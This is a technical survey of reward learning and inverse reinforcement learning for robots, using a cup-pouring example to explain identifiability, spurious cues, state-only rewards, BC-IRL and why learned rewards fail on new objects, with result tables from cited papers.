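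A designer who lists the reward's inputs by hand can leave out colour. Irrelevant features are harder to exclude from a reward that uses camera images, because the images may show other differences that coincide with cup size. For example, the large cup may also be the one with a handle, the one on the left or the one filmed in the afternoon.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested how such cues affect learned rewards. They trained each reward on pairs of recorded trajectories with the better one marked, rather than on demonstrations, and then used the reward to train a policy. In all six tasks, an agent moves from cell to cell on a small grid.

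In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. A successful agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water is correlated with success, although stopping anywhere would calm it. In the other three tasks, the cue is the goal's position or colour. This cue holds in 90% of the training environments but not in the tests. The task most like the red cup requires the agent to fetch a key. In training, most keys are yellow and most distracting objects are not, but in the tests every colour is equally likely.

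The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds and scored the policies by the true reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for standard preference learning and for IMPEC, a method they designed to reduce the problem.

| Task | Spurious cue | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal, empty grid | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Reach the goal, random obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
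| Reach the goal past lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Reach a moved goal past lava | Goal's position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Go to the right door | Door's position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |
| Fetch the key | Key's colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |

Results in the water tasks varied widely. According to Chen and colleagues, the methods differed mainly in how many of the five seeds produced a reward for the spurious goal. The same method on the same task could thus learn either the intended goal or the cue, depending on chance, as one would expect if the comparisons barely favoured one over the other.

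IMPEC selects the trajectory whose rank would be most informative about the reward, then places it in a complete ordering from best to worst. With the same number of comparisons, it had the highest mean on most tasks, though Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. On the key task it gained less than one point. This kind of selection can work only if the recordings contain exceptions to the cue. If every key in the recordings had been yellow and no other object had been, no choice of comparisons could have separated keys from yellow things.

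### What one environment can never settle

Researchers who study *identifiability* work out how much of a reward an observer could recover from unlimited demonstrations. Some differences between rewards don't matter because they never affect behaviour. For example, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding the same amount to every step of an endless task.

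A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which gives the robot an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′. Here Φ can be any function of the state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is slightly below one. If Φ is ten when the jug's lip is over the cup and zero elsewhere, the robot gains about ten points on arriving and loses ten on leaving. When the discounted extra rewards are added up over a whole trajectory, all the terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other added reward guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment.

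Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the ambiguity between two rewards *representational* if they differ only in scale, like cents and dollars, or by an added constant. This kind is harmless. Ambiguity is *experimental* if both rewards explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. With the 500 mL cup, the volume and fraction rewards appear to differ only in scale, and a cup of another size is needed to see that the ambiguity is experimental.

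How much one environment leaves open depends on what the observer can assume. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh restate the theorem for a finite number of states, known dynamics, and a reward R that depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

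(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, P_π is the same table when the robot follows the policy, and I is the identity matrix. Each inequality means that switching to action a for one step would not earn more in the long run. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, and a region of other rewards usually does too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb that nothing in the data supports.

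A maximum-entropy expert reveals more, because it sometimes takes worse actions, and their frequency shows how much worse they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated what remains open even then. They assumed that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, along with the dynamics, γ and the degree of randomness λ. For any function v of the state, the reward

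f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes the observed policy π optimal, where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. The function v turns out to be the value of each state, the total the expert expects to collect from there on.

Counting unknowns also shows that the reward is undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n degrees of freedom. Cao and colleagues explain that an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and behavior in a single environment doesn't show which.

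This freedom does no harm in the original environment, but the formula contains T, the dynamics of that environment, so the reward can fail in a different one. Pouring 25 mL into a 500 mL cup that is 55% full brings it to 60%, so a reward function might give points for the action "pour 25 mL when the cup is 55% full" instead of for reaching 60%. In a 250 mL cup, the same action brings the level to 65%, and the robot gets points for overshooting. One way to avoid this is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) lists this among the known ways to remove the ambiguity. The restriction does not help to choose between the volume and fraction rewards, because both depend only on the final state.

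Demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined for transitions that cannot happen with the demonstrated cup. Adding 25 mL of liquid never takes a 500 mL cup from 55% to 65% full, so no demonstration with that cup constrains the reward for such a jump. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinitely many trajectories from a maximum-entropy expert do not constrain the reward of unreachable transitions at all.

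Skalse and colleagues also proved a stronger result for rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward can match the true one perfectly in training, yet its average over possible next states can take any value in a new environment wherever the dynamics differ. When the robot pours into a smaller cup, the dynamics differ at almost every step. They note that the result relies on this form of reward. It describes the worst case and does not predict what a particular learner will do. They write that when the reachable states in the two environments are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some functions over others.

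### What a second environment adds

If two experts pursue the same reward in environments that differ enough, only one reward fits both, apart from an added constant. Cao and colleagues proved this for pairs of environments they call value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one a computer can check. They build a matrix from the two sets of dynamics and calculate its rank, the number of independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank was the required 35 in all 100 randomly generated trials with 18 states and five actions. Both results assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies, which no finite set of demonstrations provides.

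The reward is harder to identify with cups than with random environments. If the state includes the cup's capacity, it contains a quantity that the robot's actions never change, which Rolland and colleagues call an *exogenous variable*. They proved that the reward then cannot be identified from any number of experts. For example, adding ten points to the reward whenever the robot works with a large cup would not change any behaviour, because the robot does not choose the cup. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only pours, but not if it also chooses the cup.

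A reward can carry over to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward that fits experts' behaviour in two environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would rule out no more rewards. In their experiment, wind pushes an agent about a 10 by 10 grid. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts with different winds, a fifth added no information, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under winds that no expert had faced. The experiment varied wind rather than object size, but the condition applies to cups in the same way. In the straight-line example, pours into 250 and 500 mL cups already determine the target for a 375 mL cup.

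A rank condition is not enough to determine the reward when demonstrations are finite and imprecise, as real ones are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a simpler version of the 480 mL cup problem, a task with two states, only one of which is rewarded. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other a single action very slightly shifts the odds of reaching each state. Together the two environments satisfy the rank condition. But both experts are also almost optimal under a reward with the opposite sign, which is higher in the wrong state, and a policy trained on that reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

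They replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are, and proved that learning from two sufficiently different environments guarantees a reward that works under any dynamics. For small changes in dynamics, one environment is enough. A reward learned on the 500 mL cup may therefore still work on a 480 mL one, but those two cups are so similar that learning from both would give little assurance that the reward works on a 250 mL cup.

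Villin and colleagues measure how much each environment would reveal about each part of the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The pouring example has this form, since

−(V − a − bC)² = −V² + 2aV + 2bCV − (a + bC)².

The last term depends only on the cup, so it cannot affect the pour. The weights that matter are a, on the feature V, and b, on the feature CV. If every cup holds 500 mL, then CV is always 500 times V, and raising a by 500 while lowering b by 1 does not change the behaviour. In the terms of Villin and colleagues, the environment carries no information in the direction of that change, so no number of demonstrations in it will determine both weights. Their algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn, then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest.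 In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

### Proxies and arbitrary scores

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail on a new object. In *reward misspecification*, the reward explains the training scenes through a proxy for what the person wants. In the paper's example, a robot that watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when they wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. In *out-of-distribution misgeneralisation*, the robot has learned the right preference for the training scenes, but its reward function returns arbitrary values for objects the robot has never seen. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush for an art class may give modelling clay any score.

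In pouring, the volume reward and the colour rule are proxies that fail consistently, so anyone who knows the rule can predict which cups will overflow. The other failure is harder to predict, because a neural network might learn the 60% rule correctly for cups from 250 to 500 mL and still give the highest score to pouring 20 mL, or 90 mL, into a 60 mL espresso cup.

The two problems need different fixes. Demonstrating a pour into a small red cup removes the colour proxy but does little to constrain the network at 60 mL. For that, the robot needs demonstrations nearer to 60 mL or a way to treat the unfamiliar cup as a familiar one, as GIFT does using a language model. Mathematically, both problems arise because the demonstrations do not determine the reward for the new cup, so it depends on the learner's inductive bias.

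### Simple priors and well-chosen features

Learners tend to select simple functions from among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Perhaps the reward that people have in mind is usually simple too, in which case learners would be more likely to find it.

The pouring example gives this reply little support. The volume reward is arguably simpler than the fraction reward, because it ignores capacity. One common way to define simplicity is to prefer small weights, for example by choosing the a and b that fit the demonstrations with the smallest a² + b². If capacity is in millilitres, this gives a ≈ 0 and b ≈ 0.6, so the target for the 250 mL cup is 150 mL, which is correct. If capacity is in litres, it gives a = 240 and b = 120, and the target is 270 mL, which overflows. Many programs also subtract the average from each input before training. With only one size of cup, the adjusted capacity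 is then always zero during training, so its weight stays at zero and the target is 300 mL for every cup. The choice of units, which few people would regard as an assumption about pouring, can therefore determine whether the robot pours correctly or spills.

Restricting the features works better. If fill fraction is the only input, a single demonstration fixes the target at 60% for every cup, and colour can't interfere. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that known features can make an otherwise unidentifiable reward identifiable. They tested this on an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states and an exogenous variable for productivity. Without features, the rank was 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two environments were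 enough to recover it exactly.

If the designer provides fill fraction as the only feature, the learned reward can't represent the preference of a cook who needs a fixed volume of liquid for a stew. Good features supply information that the demonstrations lack, so they help to the extent that the designer knows what people want with cup sizes that weren't demonstrated.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) get some of that information by asking people directly in *Context Matters*. Their method starts with features that a person can understand, such as a robot's distance from a stove. How much a feature matters often depends on context. For example, distance from a stove is irrelevant when the stove is cold. For each feature, a person compares two situations and chooses the one that is better in terms of that feature, or marks them as equal. The robot uses the answers to learn a *calibrated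 feature*, which adjusts the original value to the context. It then learns a reward, as a weighted sum of calibrated features, from questions about which situation the person prefers overall.

The tests used a simulated arm carrying a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Simulated people answered the preference questions, and the score was the share of pairs of situations that the learned reward ranked correctly. The rival methods learned a shared representation from general preferences, using the same number of questions in the first stage. With calibrated features, the second stage needed a tenth as many questions for the same accuracy, and with five to ten questions the accuracy was up to 15% better. The gap narrowed when all three features depended on context. None of the tests varied the size of a cup.

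Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences about a sharp utensil, and their ratings of the result rose as they gave more answers, levelling off between 50 and 100 answers. Six of them roughly agreed on how far the utensil should stay from a person, and the other six held five different variations of that view. This disagreement is another problem for the optimistic reply, because no single built-in preference could have been right for all twelve.

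The method generated its questions at random, and in the simulated tests it failed to learn that some features stop mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest choosing the questions more actively. Applying the method to pouring would require asking whether 300 mL is equally acceptable in a 500 mL cup and a 250 mL one. That one answer would distinguish the volume reward from the fraction reward, but the question can come up only if the robot's data include both cups.

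## Why learned rewards are high only near the demonstrations

Demonstrations with 250 and 500 mL cups determined the target for a 375 mL cup only because the target had to vary linearly with cup size. A neural network doesn't have this restriction, and maximum-entropy training raises its reward for the demonstrated cups but does little to make the reward useful for other cups.

### What a training step changes

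The maximum-entropy loss is −(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) + log Z. Training adjusts the parameters of the reward function step by step against the gradient ∇L, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient of the second term is

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(R(τ)) ∇R(τ) dτ = ∫ p(τ) ∇R(τ) dτ,

because exp(R(τ))/Z is the model's probability p(τ). This is the average of ∇R over trajectories drawn from the model, so

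∇L = −(average of ∇R over the demonstrations) + (average of ∇R over the model's trajectories).

Fu and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix. In practice, the second average comes mostly from trajectories of the robot's current policy.

The effect is easiest to see if the reward function is just a table with one number for each state. A training step then changes each number by

η · (visits per demonstration − visits per practice run),

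where η is the step size. In an invented example, every demonstration leaves a 500 mL cup between 55% and 65% full, and the robot has so far managed this in 30% of its pours. With η = 1, the next step changes the rewards for the end states as follows.

| Where the pour ends | Demonstrations | Robot's practice | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mL cup, below 55% | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |
| 500 mL cup, 55% to 65% | 100% | 30% | +0.7 |
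| 500 mL cup, above 65% | 0% | 20% | −0.2 |
| 250 mL cup, any level | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The 250 mL cup appears in neither average, so its rewards keep their initial values. In a neural network, all states share the same parameters, so these rewards would change, but only as a side effect of fitting the larger cup.

How much the reward for a state is reduced depends on how often the robot ends up in that state, not on how bad the state is. The reward for underfilling is reduced more than the reward for overfilling here only because the robot underfilled more often. When the robot's pours match the demonstrations, the two averages cancel and the reward stops changing, even if it isn't yet higher for a slightly low fill than for a flooded table.

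### A ridge along the demonstrations

The learned reward is therefore high along the demonstrated trajectories and low around them. Szot and colleagues plotted learned rewards for a task in which a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre. The ideal reward would rise smoothly towards the goal from every side. Given four demonstrations, one from each corner, the maximum-entropy methods instead learned an X-shaped reward, with high values along the four paths and uniformly low values elsewhere.

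A reward that is high only near the demonstrations is good enough for copying the demonstrator from the same starting points. It is much less useful for training a policy in new situations, because reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the rewards of different attempts. If the right amount for a 375 mL cup is 225 mL, but pours of 100, 200 and 300 mL all get the same low reward, the robot can't learn from them whether to pour more or less.

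The nearest high-reward states can also lead the robot to pour the wrong amount. The demonstrated pour into cup A ends with 60 mm of liquid. If the network responds mainly to depth, its reward for the shorter cup B also peaks at 60 mm, which fills that cup to 80%.

Adversarial methods can make the reward even flatter away from the demonstrations. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that a discriminator that perfectly separates the demonstrations from the robot's behaviour gives the robot a zero or constant reward. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same problem as vanishing gradients when the two sets of behaviour do not overlap. An unfamiliar cup alone could cause this if the discriminator recognises the demonstrations by the cup in the picture.

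Diwan and colleagues add noise to the demonstrated movements and train a network to measure how close a movement is to the originals, so they don't need to train a policy against a discriminator. Their reward is smooth, but it is well defined only within the region that the noise covers. The method therefore widens the region of high reward around the demonstrations without moving it.

### What state-only rewards were meant to fix

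Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), addresses a different fault, in which rewards are tied to actions, such as points for pouring 25 mL into a cup that is 55% full. They showed that if the reward can depend on the action, training ends with a reward equal to the *advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with what the expert can expect from that state.

AIRL therefore splits the learned function into two parts:

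f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h has the form of potential shaping, so it can account for what can be inferred from the expert's actions about the value of later states. After training, only g serves as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, g recovers it up to an added constant. They also proved, conversely, that a reward must depend on the state alone if it is to give the right policy under all dynamics.

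In one test of AIRL, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The robot's two front legs were then shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body round and crawled on the hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that another method had learned on the intact robot scored −59 and did not move forward.

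In both cases, the goal stayed the same but the consequences of actions changed. The same is true of a new cup only if the designers describe the state in terms such as fill fraction and distance to the rim. A new cup then changes how fast the fill fraction rises, but not which fill fractions are good.

The proof no longer applies if the state includes the cup's capacity, an exogenous variable. The proof requires chains of possible transitions to connect all the states, but no chain connects states with different cup capacities.

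*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) restates the requirement as a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the optimal policy. With n states, P − I must have rank n − 1. If there are two cups and neither can turn into the other, P splits into two separate blocks. Each block lowers the rank of P − I by at least one, so the rank is at most n − 2 and the condition fails. The paper proves that the condition holds with high probability in large random environments, but its basic model assumes that any state can follow any other, which is not the case with two separate cups.

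They cite several reports of AIRL rewards transferring poorly and blame the reinforcement learning algorithms used with them. They propose learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh experience, which is more stable, and training the new policy with one that reuses old experience and so needs less practice. State-only rewards can also be impractical because training them requires the actual next state, which is often unavailable in recorded data or when the robot sees only part of the scene (*Hybrid-AIRL*, 2025).

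None of this removes the ridge. The X-shaped rewards in the point task were all state-only.

### BC-IRL

In 2023, Szot and colleagues proposed a different way to train the reward, called BC-IRL (behavioural cloning inverse reinforcement learning). The method is now mostly of historical interest, but their experiments are still the main controlled evidence on how far a learned reward extends beyond its demonstrations.

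The method has two levels. The inner level improves the policy on the current reward, and the outer level changes the reward so that this improvement brings the policy closer to the demonstrator:

1. The robot practises with its current policy, and the reward function scores the states it visits.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning step changes the policy's parameters from θ to θ′, making the actions that led to high rewards more likely.
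3. The new policy chooses an action for each state in a batch of demonstrations, and the loss is the average squared difference from the action the demonstrator took.
4. The reward's parameters ψ change so as to reduce that loss, and the loop starts again.

The fourth step is possible because θ′ depends on the rewards from the first step. By the chain rule,

dL/dψ = (dL/dθ′) · (dθ′/dψ).

The second factor measures how a slightly different reward would have changed the policy, and the first measures how that change would have affected the match with the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning contributes only the loss, and the policy never trains directly on the demonstrated actions.

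In the table example, a state always loses reward if the robot visits it and the demonstrator doesn't. In BC-IRL, such a state can gain reward if that makes the policy's actions more like the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator always moves the jug towards the cup, while the robot still moves it in no consistent direction. A reward that is higher 5 cm from the cup than 10 cm away makes movements towards the cup more likely. A reward that rises towards the cup can therefore lower the loss, even in places where the demonstrator never held the jug.

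BC-IRL needs demonstrations that include actions, so phone videos of people pouring would not be enough. It also needs a policy update that is differentiable with respect to the reward. This rules out soft actor-critic, a popular robot learning algorithm that reuses old experience.

Szot and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that maximum-entropy IRL aims to separate expert from non-expert behaviour, while BC-IRL aims to match the expert's actions. This explanation is incomplete because the two aims can coincide. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) restates a proof that, if the policy is fully optimised for the current reward, making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible gives exactly the maximum-entropy gradient.

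The remaining difference is that BC-IRL uses a squared error and a single, incomplete policy update. The maximum-entropy loss only requires that the best policy under the reward behave like the demonstrator. BC-IRL also requires the reward to improve an imperfect policy immediately, which seems the likelier reason for the broader slope. Szot and colleagues varied the number of policy updates per reward update, but they report only performance during training, where it made little difference.

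### New starting points

In the point task, each run lasted five steps. After learning a reward from the four demonstrations, Szot and colleagues froze it and trained a new policy from scratch for five million steps, using starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. They compared BC-IRL with AIRL, guided cost learning, an exact maximum-entropy method that computes Z by dividing the plane into cells, and f-IRL, which matches the distribution of states the expert visits. The score is the squared distance from the goal at the end of a run, so lower is better.

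| Reward learned by | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

BC-IRL's reward was clearly the best. Only f-IRL closely fits the explanation that learned rewards are high only near the demonstrations, because it did well from the original starts and consistently badly from the new ones. Guided cost learning failed from both, so its problem was not transfer. Exact maximum entropy did only slightly worse from the new starts than from the original ones.

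A single bad run may explain AIRL's average. The paper describes the ± figures as standard errors over three runs, but three non-negative averages cannot have a standard error larger than their mean. If the figures are standard deviations instead, two of the AIRL runs ended close to the goal and one ended far away.

Longer training also helped AIRL, whose new policy reached 0.08 after 15 million steps instead of five million. All four demonstrated paths end at the goal, so the arms of the X cross there, and a robot that explores for long enough will find this high point in the reward. Most of AIRL's deficit therefore came from a reward that peaked in roughly the right place but gave the robot too little guidance towards it.

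Longer practice may not help a robot with a new cup. The point's goal was in the same place wherever the point started, but the mug demonstrations end with 300 mL in a 500 mL cup, which is impossible with a 250 mL cup. Unless the reward function treats 150 mL in the small cup as equivalent, there may be no high reward for the correct amount.

A harder version of the task added an obstacle, with 50 steps per run and 100 demonstrations. From new starts, BC-IRL's lead over exact maximum entropy almost disappeared (0.79 ± 0.65 against 0.83 ± 0.01), and AIRL scored 1.42. Szot and colleagues also tried two hand-written rewards. One gave a reward only at the goal, and the policy trained on it never got any closer to the goal. The other rewarded each reduction in distance to the goal, and it beat BC-IRL's learned reward. When someone already knows the right distance to measure, as with the gap between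 lip and rim, writing the reward by hand may work better than learning it.

### More distant goals

The larger experiment used a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. The robot had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations came from a policy that Szot and colleagues had trained on a hand-written reward, and all the demonstrated goals lay within a cube with 20 cm sides. In training, the BC-IRL policy reached 100% of goals in this cube and the AIRL policy reached 96%. The tests used larger cubes, the largest of which had 55 cm sides and about 21 times the volume.

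This experiment compares reward transfer and policy transfer directly. Besides BC-IRL and AIRL, it includes plain behavioural cloning and GAIL, an adversarial method that produces a policy but no reusable reward. The table gives success rates.

| What transferred | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
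| BC-IRL policy, unchanged | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy, unchanged | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Behavioural cloning policy, unchanged | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | 88% | 58% | 37% |

In the 40 cm cube, practising on the learned reward worked far better than reusing the old policy, even with AIRL's reward. In the 55 cm cube, practising on AIRL's reward was no better than reusing AIRL's unchanged policy. (The paper's appendix gives 38% instead of 34% for AIRL's reward, which equals the unchanged policy's result.) A learned reward can therefore be useful for new practice somewhat beyond the demonstrations, but not further out. BC-IRL extended this range, though about a quarter of its attempts in the largest cube still failed. Excluding the demonstrated region from the test goals hardly changed the results in that cube, which were 78% for BC-IRL's reward and 34% for AIRL's.

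More demonstrations from the same region did not help much. With five demonstrations, BC-IRL's reward scored 69% in the largest cube and AIRL's scored 42%. Both differed from their scores with 100 demonstrations by no more than the spread between runs. If a shortage of data had caused the failures, twenty times as many demonstrations should have made a clearer difference.

AIRL's results also depended on whether training started with a new policy or the old one. When the test goals lay outside the demonstrated region but within the 25 cm cube, new policies trained with AIRL's reward reached 100% success in that set of runs, while the old policy reached only 5% after further training with the same reward. The old policy may have been stuck on the ridge, although Szot and colleagues don't investigate the cause. With BC-IRL's reward, policies reached 100% either way.

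The third task gives less support to the claim that BC-IRL transfers better. A three-fingered hand had to bring each fingertip to a target after a single demonstration. From the most varied starting positions, the error was 0.0061 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.0117 with AIRL's. But most of this gap was already present in training, where the errors were 0.002 and 0.007, and both grew by between 0.004 and 0.005.

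All these tests are indirect evidence about cups, because they varied starts and goals but not the size of any object. Reaching for a point also involves no liquid, which behaves differently in a new container.

### Work since BC-IRL

Chen, Zou and colleagues compared their method, PIRO, with about a dozen others. They did not include BC-IRL, which they say has no guarantee of stable training. PIRO uses the maximum-entropy gradient and limits how much the reward may change in each step. On a 7 by 7 grid with random starting cells, it recovered a reward that closely matched the true one, the negative distance to the goal, over the whole grid. The gradient can therefore still produce a reward that rises smoothly toward the goal if training covers every part of the space. In a second test, a policy trained on PIRO's reward landed a simulated spacecraft safely in most attempts after the researchers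 added wind.

*TW-CRL* (2025) tested new goal positions in a maze. The goal was in a single cell in the demonstrations, but it could be in any cell in the hardest setting. GAIL's average return fell from 159 to 55, while the paper's own method fell only from 253 to 221. The goal also moved during training, so the test does not show how well a frozen reward would have worked.

Other recent methods deliberately make the reward high only near the demonstrations. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) first train a policy π to imitate the demonstrations, then define the reward as α(log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)), where p spreads its probability evenly over all actions and α sets the scale. In familiar states, demonstrated actions get a positive reward and other actions get a negative one. The network is built so that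 in unfamiliar states π falls back to p and the reward is zero, which encourages the robot to return to the demonstrations. The method improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, to at least 90% success on five of six simulated tasks. A real robot learned its task in under 30 minutes of practice. The method works well for perfecting a demonstrated task, but if the network treats a new cup as unfamiliar, a clean pour and a spill both get zero reward.

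Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, extract a reward from a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. They prove that this reward correctly ranks the actions in any one state if the expert fits the maximum-entropy model. It cannot compare different states, because each state's scores contain an unknown constant. For example, it could rank two tilt speeds at a given moment, but it cannot be used to judge whether a cup that is 60% full is better than one that is overflowing.

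A more promising route is to replace the neural network with a short program. In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system tracks points on the gripper and the objects, and expresses their positions relative to the objects. A language model then proposes a formula for progress, and a separate search tunes its thresholds and weights on five demonstrations. A formula such as "distance from peg to hole" has a slope everywhere, so the reward cannot be high only near the five demonstrated paths, though the formula can still measure the wrong thing. The program only supplements a separate signal for success or failure, in a way that does not change which policy is best. Xu and colleagues report that in real-world tests of inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a bulb, the learned reward worked for new positions, camera angles and objects without retraining.

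Experiments still usually vary the object's position. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) lists one block size, a 4 cm cube, for its simulated pushing task and varies the block's starting position within a 10 by 6 cm area.

BC-IRL also judges its reward on the same demonstrations it learns from, so its loss does not directly test the reward in a new setting. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar two-level structure without demonstrations. The inner level trains a policy on one set of environments, and the outer level adjusts the reward so that this policy does well on a second set it never trained on. For pouring, the second set could contain cups of other sizes. The outer level would then need to score those pours without relying on the learned reward, such as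 by weighing the liquid that ends up in the cup and on the table.

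## How the failure shows and how to test for it

A reward function with only a few wrong scores can still train a robot to spill. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which will be a bad pour if the reward function overrates one by enough.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 ways of pouring into a new cup. The learned reward scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these, a clean pour, gets 1 point. The other pour floods the table but gets 2 points. A natural test is to take random pairs of pours and check whether the better one scores higher. Only 0.2% of pairs include the flood, so the learned reward ranks at least 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises it floods the table every time.

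Maximum-entropy IRL can correct a reward that scores overfilling too highly while it is still learning that reward, because the robot overfills the cup during practice and the next update lowers the score for doing so. Once someone freezes the reward for use with a new cup, the score stays fixed, and more practice makes the robot overfill the cup more consistently.

### Accurate rewards and poor policies

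In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how large the gap can be between a reward's test accuracy and the behaviour it produces. They learned rewards from comparisons between trajectories, not from demonstrations. In their three main simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target (Reacher), a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and a robot scratches a given spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

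Each task had a known true reward and an expert policy trained on it. The researchers recorded 324 trajectories in which the expert took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They used the true reward to mark the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, then trained a small neural network to learn a reward from the marked pairs. They then trained one new policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

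| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the successful policy did. So the training had worked, and the reward was at fault.

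The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the learned reward also had eight irrelevant inputs, including the joint speeds. In the training data, speed was very weakly correlated with reward. A small positive weight on speed hardly changes the ranking of ordinary trajectories, but a spinning arm reaches speeds that the data did not contain, where the same weight produces a large score. Removing all eight inputs improved the policy greatly.

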